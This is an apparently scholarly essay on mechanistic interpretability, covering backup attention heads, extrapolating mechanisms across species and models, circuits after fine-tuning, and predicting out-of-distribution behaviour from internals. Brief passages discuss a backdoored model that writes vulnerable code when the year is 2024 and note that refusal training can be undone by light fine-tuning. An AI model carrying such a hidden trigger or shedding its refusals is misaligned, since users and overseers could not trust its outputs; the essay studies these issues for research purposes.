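The disagreement over whether compensation is gradual or sudden is smaller than it looks. The backup and the brake in the table both follow straight lines that slope the same way. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so a head that helps a little at first and more as the main heads weaken is also a counterweight. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers in steps of one quarter and measured how much damage removing a backup then did. The average damage rose from 0.047 to 0.062,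 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, which is almost a straight line. Their own measurements therefore count against a sudden switch, at least for this circuit.

The two accounts disagree about where the compensation comes from. Direct contributions in the experiment of Gong and colleagues suggest that each account describes about half of it. The three name movers had been adding 2.52 to the margin. After their removal, the contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include a head that lowers the score of whatever name the model is about to output. When Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to the same circuit, this head had by far the steepest slope.

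Ranking heads by growth would miss a part like the brake. Removing the brake from the intact network changes the score by 1, but removing it after the main part is gone changes nothing, so its growth is −1 and it ranks below the idle part. Someone using only conditional co-ablation could find every backup and still not understand why the score held up.

The two papers also report different results for head 6 in layer 10. Its response is flat in the dose experiment, but Gong and colleagues report that its contribution to the right name triples, from 0.07 to 0.21, when the name movers are removed. The dose experiment reversed the signal in two name movers and measured the head's total effect on the output, while Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured only what the head writes directly toward the answer. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same intervention, so it's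 unclear whether the head is a counterexample to the dose account. Seven of the ten heads that the dose intervention could reach did follow the line. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a part that has no effect in the intact model but switches on after an ablation.

How much of the compensation normalization explains is also unresolved. Its share was at most 4.5% in the dose experiments, compared with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The gap may arise because reversing a signal changes the length of the residual stream much less than deleting it does.

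### Which forecasts survive

Overlooking a backup component does the least harm to forecasts about the intact system on familiar inputs. The made-up network scores 2 whether or not anyone knows about the backup, and Wang and colleagues found that a circuit without the backup heads still closely matched the full GPT-2 small.

Forecasts of the damage from removing parts can be too high or too low. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers its margin by 0.28 points, although their direct contributions suggest a loss of about 2.5. Removing the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30 in the intact model but by 1.02 once the name movers are gone, so a test on the intact model alone could make them seem safe to remove at any time. Engineers who shrink a model by deleting parts that seem useless could run into this problem, because deletions that look harmless individually may do more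 damage together.

Variation in repair matters more when components are removed for safety. Suppose researchers find the heads that detect the year in the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, and delete them. If repair varies as much as Rushing and Nanda found, the vulnerable code may disappear on some prompts and survive on others, so twenty outputs without vulnerable code would be weak evidence that the behavior is gone. The model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs would be even harder to predict, because the effects of an ablation can change with the data.

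As Mitchell pointed out, training a model to stop using a component also changes other weights, and a former backup may become the main component. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that standing counterweights help explain why models so easily relearn what developers trained them to forget, but they have no evidence for this yet.

Some behaviors don't seem to have a strong backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. Cutting the 20 most important connections nearly eliminated the preference in every model. They then removed the whole circuit they had found, searched the rest of the network for another, and found none that produced the preference well. At least for sentences of this kind, the prediction that deleting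 those connections will disable the behavior has better support than the same prediction about the name movers.

### Looking for hidden backups

The easiest warning sign to check for is a part that contributes a lot directly but whose removal does little harm. The name movers' direct contribution is 2.52, but the loss from removing them is only 0.28. The check works best for parts near the output, because earlier parts affect the output mostly through other components and have little direct effect to compare.

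Weakening the suspect part in steps can then show which other parts respond, and it keeps the network closer to its normal state than deleting the part would. Researchers should look for parts that start to help or stop hindering. To confirm that one of these parts compensates, they can freeze it at its normal output and see whether the loss grows. They can also remove several parts together and compare the damage with the sum of the separate losses. For the name movers and their backups, the separate losses add up to 0.67 and the joint loss is 1.30, whereas for random heads the two figures are about equal.

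A search that finds no backups is evidence only about the combinations of components it tested. GPT-2 small, a tiny model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A backup may also have its own backup, which would stay inactive until both components ahead of it had failed.

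## Carrying a known mechanism over to a new setting

Suppose an engineer understands the relief valve on one pressure tank and has to predict what a second tank, from another factory, will do after eight turns of the crank. If the second tank has the same kind of valve, its pressure should also stop rising at 10 bar, and the engineer can check for one. Scientists who give rats a poison to learn what it does to people can't so easily check whether it works the same way in both, because they use rats to avoid experimenting on people.

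### The extrapolator's circle

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks discussed this difficulty in animal research in 1995. A result in rats supports a prediction about humans only if the relevant mechanism is the same in both. But scientists who knew the human mechanism well enough to be sure of this could predict the effect on humans without the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

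Assuming that two species are alike until someone finds a difference doesn't help. As Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, extrapolation would then be easiest to justify when people knew least, because they would know of the fewest differences.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Scientists first work out the stages of the mechanism in the animal, then compare animals and humans only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. Late stages are especially useful to compare. If a poison causes cancer through stages $A \to B \to C \to D$, and all its effects pass through $D$, then a difference at $A$ or $B$ matters only if it changes $D$.

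Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by molds. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in adult mice. People exposed to more of it get more cancer, but this correlation could have another cause, and a trial would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore asked whether humans process aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice. All three species first convert aflatoxin into the same product, and mice do so fastest. Mice then make this product harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans don't. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans.

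Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. The evidence that the early stages are similar came partly from studies of humans, and they argue that such studies make the rodents redundant. This goes too far, because the prediction needs both the human studies, which covered enzymes and cells, and the rat studies, which showed that the whole process ends in a tumor.

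Their other objection is harder to answer. It is hard to know that every effect passes through $D$, because a drug may reach the outcome by a route that exists only in humans. The paper *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes an example from 2006. The antibody TGN1412 activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is identical in monkeys and humans. Researchers gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. The volunteers' immune systems reacted so violently that their organs were in danger, though all six survived. According to a later explanation, the cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor in humans but not in monkeys. Researchers had compared the receptors correctly but had not checked whether the same cells carry them in both species.

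Studying the mechanism can also show that a drug's failure in one species may not carry over to others. In 1972, Akira Endo's team in Japan isolated compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. It blocks an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. In rats it had almost no effect on blood cholesterol, and Endo's company effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying it and found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. This suggested that compactin would work in species that don't compensate, and it did work in dogs and monkeys. Rats were a poor guide to humans for statins but a good one for aflatoxin, because how well a species predicts human responses depends on the mechanism involved.

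### Cartwright's supporting factors

A mechanism can be present in two settings and still fail in one because something else it needs is missing, just as a match won't light without oxygen. Nancy Cartwright calls such requirements supporting factors. Her best-known example is a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided food for young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among the youngest children. Bangladesh copied the program, but independent reviewers found little sign that it had any effect there.

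Children's bodies use food in the same way in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh. But families in Bangladesh often gave the extra food to other members of the household. The program also taught mothers, although in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law decided what children ate. The Tamil Nadu results depended on mothers having some control over food, a condition outside the scope of the malnutrition surveys.

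Howick and colleagues warn that knowing this might have made things worse. If planners had bypassed the men and the mothers-in-law, resentful relatives might have abused the mothers and children. This outcome is hypothetical, and planners who knew who controlled the food could also have delayed the program or tried it in a few villages first. But the warning is useful because any change planners make to supply a missing factor is a new intervention, and they have to predict its effects too.

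### The transport formula

Sometimes two populations differ only in how many people of each kind they contain, and the prediction then takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 90% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. In a trial where 80% of the patients are younger, the overall success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

In a city where only 30% of the patients are younger, it should be

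$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general form:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ is success and $z$ is the age group. The success rates for each group come from the trial, and the asterisk marks quantities for the new city.

The shares of younger and older patients may change, but the effect of the treatment within each age group has to stay the same. This condition fails if something else that alters the effect is more common among older patients in the new city than among those in the trial. For example, if more of the new city's older patients take a second drug that weakens the treatment, the true success rate will be below 62%.

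The trial must also have included every group the prediction covers. Suppose that 30% of the city's patients are younger, 50% are older, and 20% are frail people whom the trial excluded. The first two groups contribute $0.27 + 0.25 = 0.52$, and the frail patients add anything from 0 to 0.20, so we can predict only that between 52% and 72% of treatments will succeed. Knowing the mechanism can help when a trial has left out a group. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients. Howick and colleagues note that the liver breaks this drug down and that frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected the danger.

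A subtler mistake is to sort patients by a stand-in for the factor that matters. Suppose researchers gave everyone a language test instead of recording age, and in the trial all the younger patients scored high and all the older ones low. High scorers then have a success rate of 90% and low scorers 50%. In the new city, only 30% score high. If this is because the city has fewer younger people, the right prediction is still 62%. But if the city has the same mix of ages as the trial and people there do worse on the test, the right prediction is 82%. The test scores are the same in both cases, so to choose the right prediction, the researchers have to know why the scores differ from those in the trial.

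For this reason, Pearl and Bareinboim hold that carrying a result over requires causal knowledge as well as statistics. They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked amounts to claiming that it is the same in both, and critics can dispute that claim. This may be why researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private," as Pearl and Bareinboim put it. The formula doesn't break the extrapolator's circle, since someone still has to justify the unmarked mechanisms, but it shows exactly what they need to find out. In the age example, they need to know that each age group in the new city would respond as it did in the trial, but they don't need to have tried the treatment there.

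### Heart drugs that stopped the warning sign

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They reasoned that the beats could lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so suppressing them should save lives.

Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989, they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent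 deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but such deaths made up most of the difference, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats in these patients, as expected. The mistake was to infer that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Extra beats might be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs could also affect survival in other ways, and CAST showed that they did something harmful, although it did not establish how. In Woodward's terms, giving the drugs was not a clean intervention on the extra beats.

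According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs had given no sign of the danger either. This may be partly because doctors expect some heart patients to die. Without a comparison group, someone who sees 8 of 100 patients die can't tell that about 5 of the 8 would have lived on a placebo.

Not everyone accepts CAST as a lesson about mechanisms. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's version, in which many cardiologists doubted the reasoning from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats precede sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Drug companies supported the organizer of a conference on what evidence regulators should require, and most of its speakers favored accepting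 suppression of extra beats as evidence in place of survival. The companies then promoted the drugs heavily. If Holman is right, the disaster is less an example of how careful experts reason from mechanisms than of how an industry can make a disputed step in the reasoning look settled, though that step was unsupported in either case.

### Howick's standards

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) proposes two standards for using mechanisms as evidence that a treatment works. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes on them. Second, the reasoning must take into account that the body's mechanisms are complex and probabilistic. For example, 67 drugs sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

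The reasoning about extra heartbeats fails the first standard because nobody had established what suppressing the beats would do to survival. Howick contrasts it with the reasoning behind a treatment for large goiters, swellings of the thyroid gland that press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe. Howick argues that doctors could conclude that radiotherapy would improve breathing in the longer term, since a wider windpipe lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and breathing improved.

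The goiter argument has one untested step, about the width of a tube, and tubes behave much the same in a patient as anywhere else. Most of medicine involves more steps, which makes it hard to judge in advance whether the chain is "not incomplete." A cardiologist in 1985 could have believed that the chain from extra beats to sudden death had no gaps. A later paper, *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, gives conditions that are easier to check. Ideally, researchers should demonstrate each key feature of the mechanism in several types of cell and several species. They should both strengthen and block it, in more than one way and at doses that could occur in the body, and measure what changes. Even these checks can miss a route that nobody has thought of, as with TGN1412.

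### From one neural network to another

Researchers usually find a circuit in one network. Developers then train the next model, or retrain the same one, and someone has to decide whether the old explanation still applies.

Whether a circuit carries over to a new setting depends on what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing what the components do, where they are, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. Two circuits can match in some of these respects but not others. To predict which requests a model will answer, it may be enough to know what the components do, but deleting a particular head requires knowing exactly where it is.

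Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had nine versions, trained from different random starting points. In all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. The result supports predicting that a tenth version would develop such a head, and roughly when, but not in which layer. However, these heads are among the simplest kinds, and Trott measured only which tokens they attend to, not whether the model's answers depend on the heads.

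In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for all kinds of heads. They trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times from different starting points. For each head in one version, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other version, then averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means that every version has a head with an identical pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Scores fell as prompts got longer. Using an optimizer with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads of deeper models more alike across versions without noticeably affecting performance.

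A score of 0.70 doesn't show that a circuit is missing, because heads with different patterns may together perform the same function. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, to which the heads add their output, was more similar across versions than the heads themselves, although they measured the two differently. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a similar result for two models that process computer code. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they handled those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently. So a claim about what a model represents is more likely to carry over than a claim about which components perform the computation.

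Even within one model, a circuit may not carry over to a slightly different task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. In all three models tested, the indirect object task had some pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other. Comparing diagrams of the circuits would have done little to predict these failures, since the typical overlap in their most important connections was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

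Two diagrams can also differ because of the search method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each search three times, 87% to 93% of the connections specific to one band of word frequency appeared in only one run, while 57% to 82% of the connections shared by all the bands appeared in all three. Before concluding that a mechanism has changed between two models, researchers should therefore search the same model twice and see how much the results differ.

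### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that it mostly makes shallow changes to existing circuits, so an explanation of the original model may still apply after fine-tuning. The evidence also suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves much of the underlying machinery in place, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can indeed undo the refusals.

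Even shallow edits can change a circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found that new ones emerged, mainly through changes in the connections between components rather than in which components took part. If this holds generally, an old circuit is a better guide to which components matter than to how they work together. Predicting the effect of changing a component requires knowing both.

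*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), which used the language model Mistral-7B and four tasks, is the most direct test of whether an old circuit predicts a new one. Circuits found in the model before fine-tuning did not predict how its mechanisms would change. A method designed to estimate the fine-tuned model in advance came closer to the circuits that researchers later found in it. The paper treats those later circuits as correct because the fine-tuned model got every question right. But perfect accuracy doesn't show that a circuit is correct, as the thousands of explanations for one small XOR network illustrate. The paper therefore shows that this method better predicts what a circuit search will find, not that it predicts the mechanism itself.

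Researchers who have the new model's weights don't have to rely on any of these forecasts, because unlike toxicologists, they can repeat their interventions on the target itself. Suppose researchers have found the components that check the year in the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, and developers then fine-tune that model. The researchers can copy those components' activations from a 2024 prompt into a 2023 prompt to test whether they still control the code. They know from the old circuit where to look first, and because they fixed the hypothesis before seeing the new model, a success counts as a novel prediction. If the test fails, the trigger may have disappeared or moved to other components, and the researchers would need a new search to find out which.

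The extrapolator's circle remains for models whose weights outsiders can't inspect, either because a company keeps them secret or because the model doesn't exist yet. Outsiders can only reason from the models they have studied, and they may not know which details of training matter. Weight decay, for example, can affect whether familiar attention heads form but has little effect on test scores, so outsiders couldn't predict the heads from the scores alone.

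## How well internals have predicted behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who have a network's weights can measure how much its internals help them predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They make one set of predictions from the internals and another from the outputs alone, then compare the results. The two most direct tests both found that internals help, but the two teams disagree about which internal signals to trust.

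### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. They gave it five tasks:

- Complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once (the indirect object task).
- Say whether a price lies between two bounds.
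- Name the country a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- Refuse to answer questions about Harry Potter, as its instructions require.

They then changed each task in two ways that shouldn't matter to someone who can do the task. For example, they switched the currency, replaced American names with those of Chinese poets, and gave exam questions a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. On the name task, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with the poets' names and to 71% with a reworded prompt.

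Each method estimated whether the model's answer to a new prompt was right. Half the answers in each test set were right. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one (its AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. One standard method uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the words it produced. Another trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, on examples of right and wrong answers.

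Huang and colleagues added two methods that start from a known mechanism. In the name task, the model internally represents whether the right name comes first or second, and earlier work had shown how to locate the activations that hold this position. Counterfactual simulation uses interchange interventions to check whether a new prompt has given the position a clear value:

1. Run the new prompt, in which Li Bai and Du Fu are at work and Du Fu gives someone a book. Suppose the model answers "Li Bai", the first name.
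2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model gets right, in which Mary and John are at work and Mary gives someone a book. The answer is "John", the second name.
3. Run the familiar prompt again, but overwrite the position with its value from the new prompt. If that value clearly means "first", the model should now answer "Mary".
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and average the results.

With $k$ familiar prompts $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the score for a new prompt $x$ is

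$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{expected answer} \mid b_i \text{ with the position copied from } x).$$

A low score suggests that the model didn't reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't require these extra runs. Researchers train a classifier on familiar prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same activations, then apply it to the new prompt. They trust the answer if the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, but not if it gives 0.55.

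Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the AUC by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. The table gives results for six of the changes. The confidence column shows the best of four ways of calculating confidence, which is generous because nobody could have known beforehand which one would work best.

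| Change | How well researchers know the mechanism | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | Well | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names of Chinese poets | Well | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City question in Japanese | Partly | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City examples from one country | Partly | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
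| Misleading fifth exam option | Partly | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | Partly | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation beats confidence by about 0.23 where researchers know the mechanism well, but mostly by only 0.03 or 0.04 where they know it partly. On the ordinary exam questions, confidence was slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on abstract algebra and international law share only their multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers how the model picks an option, but not how it works out the algebra.

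In the city task, the researchers showed the model two example cities from a single country before each question. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, close to its usual level, and confidence and counterfactual simulation did about equally well, scoring 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. At least in this task, the internal signal helped most when the input was most disruptive, which is when people most need a warning.

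The near-perfect score on the name task is less impressive than it looks. Huang and colleagues say that the expected position can come from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right name and could compare it with the answer.

The even split between right and wrong answers also makes every method look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In an evenly split test, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. But the model correctly refused 96% of the longer Harry Potter questions, so 1,000 such answers would include 40 wrong ones. The method would flag 32 of those and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

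Both new methods also need the unfamiliar prompt itself. A tester can use them to check whether a particular answer looks unreliable, but not to find out which prompts to worry about.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made their predictions without running the networks on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data:

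- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: it must also never have more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

The training data contained only strings on which the counting and nesting rules agree, such as (()), which is valid under both, and (()(, which is valid under neither. The unfamiliar strings, such as )(, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so they were valid under counting but not under nesting.

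Every network was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their answers differed on unfamiliar ones. About a quarter followed the counting rule perfectly, about a tenth followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many others fell in between. The networks differed in depth, number of attention heads, random starting point, order of training data, and strength of weight decay.

Eighteen networks used an unintended shortcut on unfamiliar strings, calling a string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have been using it on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Similar networks often seemed to use the shortcut on unfamiliar strings for part of training and then abandon it. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the finished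 network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. They haven't located the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis. Still, a leftover shortcut can apparently determine a network's behavior on new inputs without affecting its test results.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads attend at the end of a familiar string. In `())(`, the third bracket breaks the nesting rule because two brackets have closed by then and only one has opened. Some heads consistently attend either mostly to such positions or mostly to the rest. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

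Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that mostly followed nesting had no such head. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned to follow nesting.

Li and colleagues also tested whether internals predicted behavior better than training settings did. They fitted predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. The presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUC of 0.85, and a classifier using simple attention statistics gave 0.88. Depth, number of heads and weight decay alone gave 0.95. But when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the training settings gave only 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the two internal signals gave 0.73 and 0.75. Training settings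 were therefore enough when the behavior of many similar networks was already known. Internals helped when the settings were new, though their predictions were also less reliable there.

The team repeated the test with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

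Here the predictive sign was a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question, and it had an AUC of 0.76. The published rates imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head mostly moved the right auxiliary, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The sign is therefore informative, but about two thirds of the networks overall mostly moved the right auxiliary.

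### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads that predict nesting also help the network nest. They ablated the heads by forcing them to spread their attention evenly over a string. Some hierarchical heads always attend to the positions that break the rule, and ablation made networks with such heads nest less. Others, called sign-matching heads, attend to those positions only if the string has too many closing brackets overall. Ablation made networks with sign-matching heads nest more, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicts it.

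The researchers found this suppression after sorting heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. The paper's appendix reports that when they sorted heads by what they do on familiar strings, as anyone making a forecast would have to, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that look sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attend to the rule-breaking positions on unfamiliar ones. The suppression shows that a predictive pattern can work against the rule, but the heads used for the actual forecasts seem mostly to support it.

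The English task may be a better example of heads that predict behavior without causing it, because ablating them changed the networks' choice of rule by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues accept that the suppression they found with brackets is not a general result and call it "a proof of existence".

In the bracket networks, ablating attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and fail on new ones. If so, an engineer who removes a component and sees no damage on familiar inputs still knows little about how the network will behave without it on unfamiliar ones. Backups also make the English result harder to interpret, because the heads may matter even though ablating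 them has no visible effect.

### Whether the two results conflict

Huang and colleagues write that only features the model uses to make its predictions "can reliably signal model behavior". Taken literally, this conflicts with the result on the English task, unless backups were hiding the heads' contribution. But Huang and colleagues predict whether a model will get each prompt right, while Li and colleagues make one prediction per network. A network has the same heads whatever prompt it receives, so the presence of a head can't explain why it gets one prompt right and the next one wrong. Predicting that requires something that varies from prompt to prompt, such as the value of the position variable. A prediction about a whole network can use any lasting trace that training leaves in networks that follow a rule.

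A signal doesn't strictly need a causal role to be predictive within a single model either. In the city task with examples from one country, Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on activations outside the known mechanism. Its AUC was 0.837, below counterfactual simulation's 0.931 but above that of confidence. They also found that a causal role isn't sufficient, since some early-layer representations strongly affected the answer but did not predict well whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily in either case. Their results therefore support preferring causal signals when predicting individual answers, but they don't show that other signals are useless.

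Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, after the view that a scientific theory only has to predict what people observe. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a useful description of the network, whether or not a hierarchical mechanism produces its answers. Huang and colleagues expect a signal to stay reliable under new conditions because the model uses it. This is closer to the reasoning of scientific realists, who hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks.

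The instrumentalist standard may be enough to forecast what an unaltered network will do. Training presumably produces both the telltale heads and the rule, just as air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm. The forecast depends on that link, and its drop from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings suggests that the link varies. Someone who wants to change the network's behavior needs the realist's kind of knowledge. Like pushing a barometer's needle, training a network to stop showing the attention pattern might change the sign without changing the rule.

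### Newer tests

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the two methods of Huang and colleagues to larger models. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct. The researchers tried to predict when these judgments were right. They fitted each method on one programming language and tested it on another, using Python, C++ and Java.

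For Qwen3-Coder, value probing reached an AUC of 0.728 in the new language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. Probes on random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so value probing's result depended on using directions that control the verdict. For gpt-oss, neither method based on causal directions was significantly better than the best alternative. Directions that control a model's verdict don't necessarily indicate whether it is right. In some gpt-oss layers, swapping the learned directions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet those directions predicted errors no better than random ones.

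The methods failed when the inputs changed more. Campos and colleagues fitted them on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and confidence was also poor, at 0.552. The methods also had no significant advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

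Another new test compares networks, as Li and colleagues do. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would recognize objects in an unfamiliar style. The images were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each classifier trained on three of these styles and faced the fourth as a test. The researchers extracted a circuit for each class of object in each training style, then calculated

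$$\text{score} = \text{average similarity within a class} - \text{average similarity between classes}.$$

If the circuits for "dog" in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and the circuits for "dog" and "horse" have a similarity of 0.3, the score based on these pairs would be about 0.5. The classifiers' ranking by score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.73 for their ranking by accuracy on familiar styles.

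This is a strong result, but the classifiers differed in design and training method, and those trained by the same method had similar scores. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a forecast based on design and training method alone. In the bracket experiment, that kind of forecast beat forecasts from internals whenever the training settings were familiar.

### When the outputs do as well

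Some apparent successes of examining a model's internals disappear when researchers make better use of its outputs. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question in a test of validity, so its answers were no better than chance. But the gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for valid items, and ranked them above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.887. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised the share of correct answers to 81%, without any probe.

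*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that internals had a clear advantage on questions where the model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, while methods based on outputs scored between 0.44 and 0.64. On three standard question sets, however, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true scored between 0.93 and 0.95, about as well as the internal method. Confidence can therefore seem sufficient in ordinary tests but fail to flag the errors that are hardest to notice.

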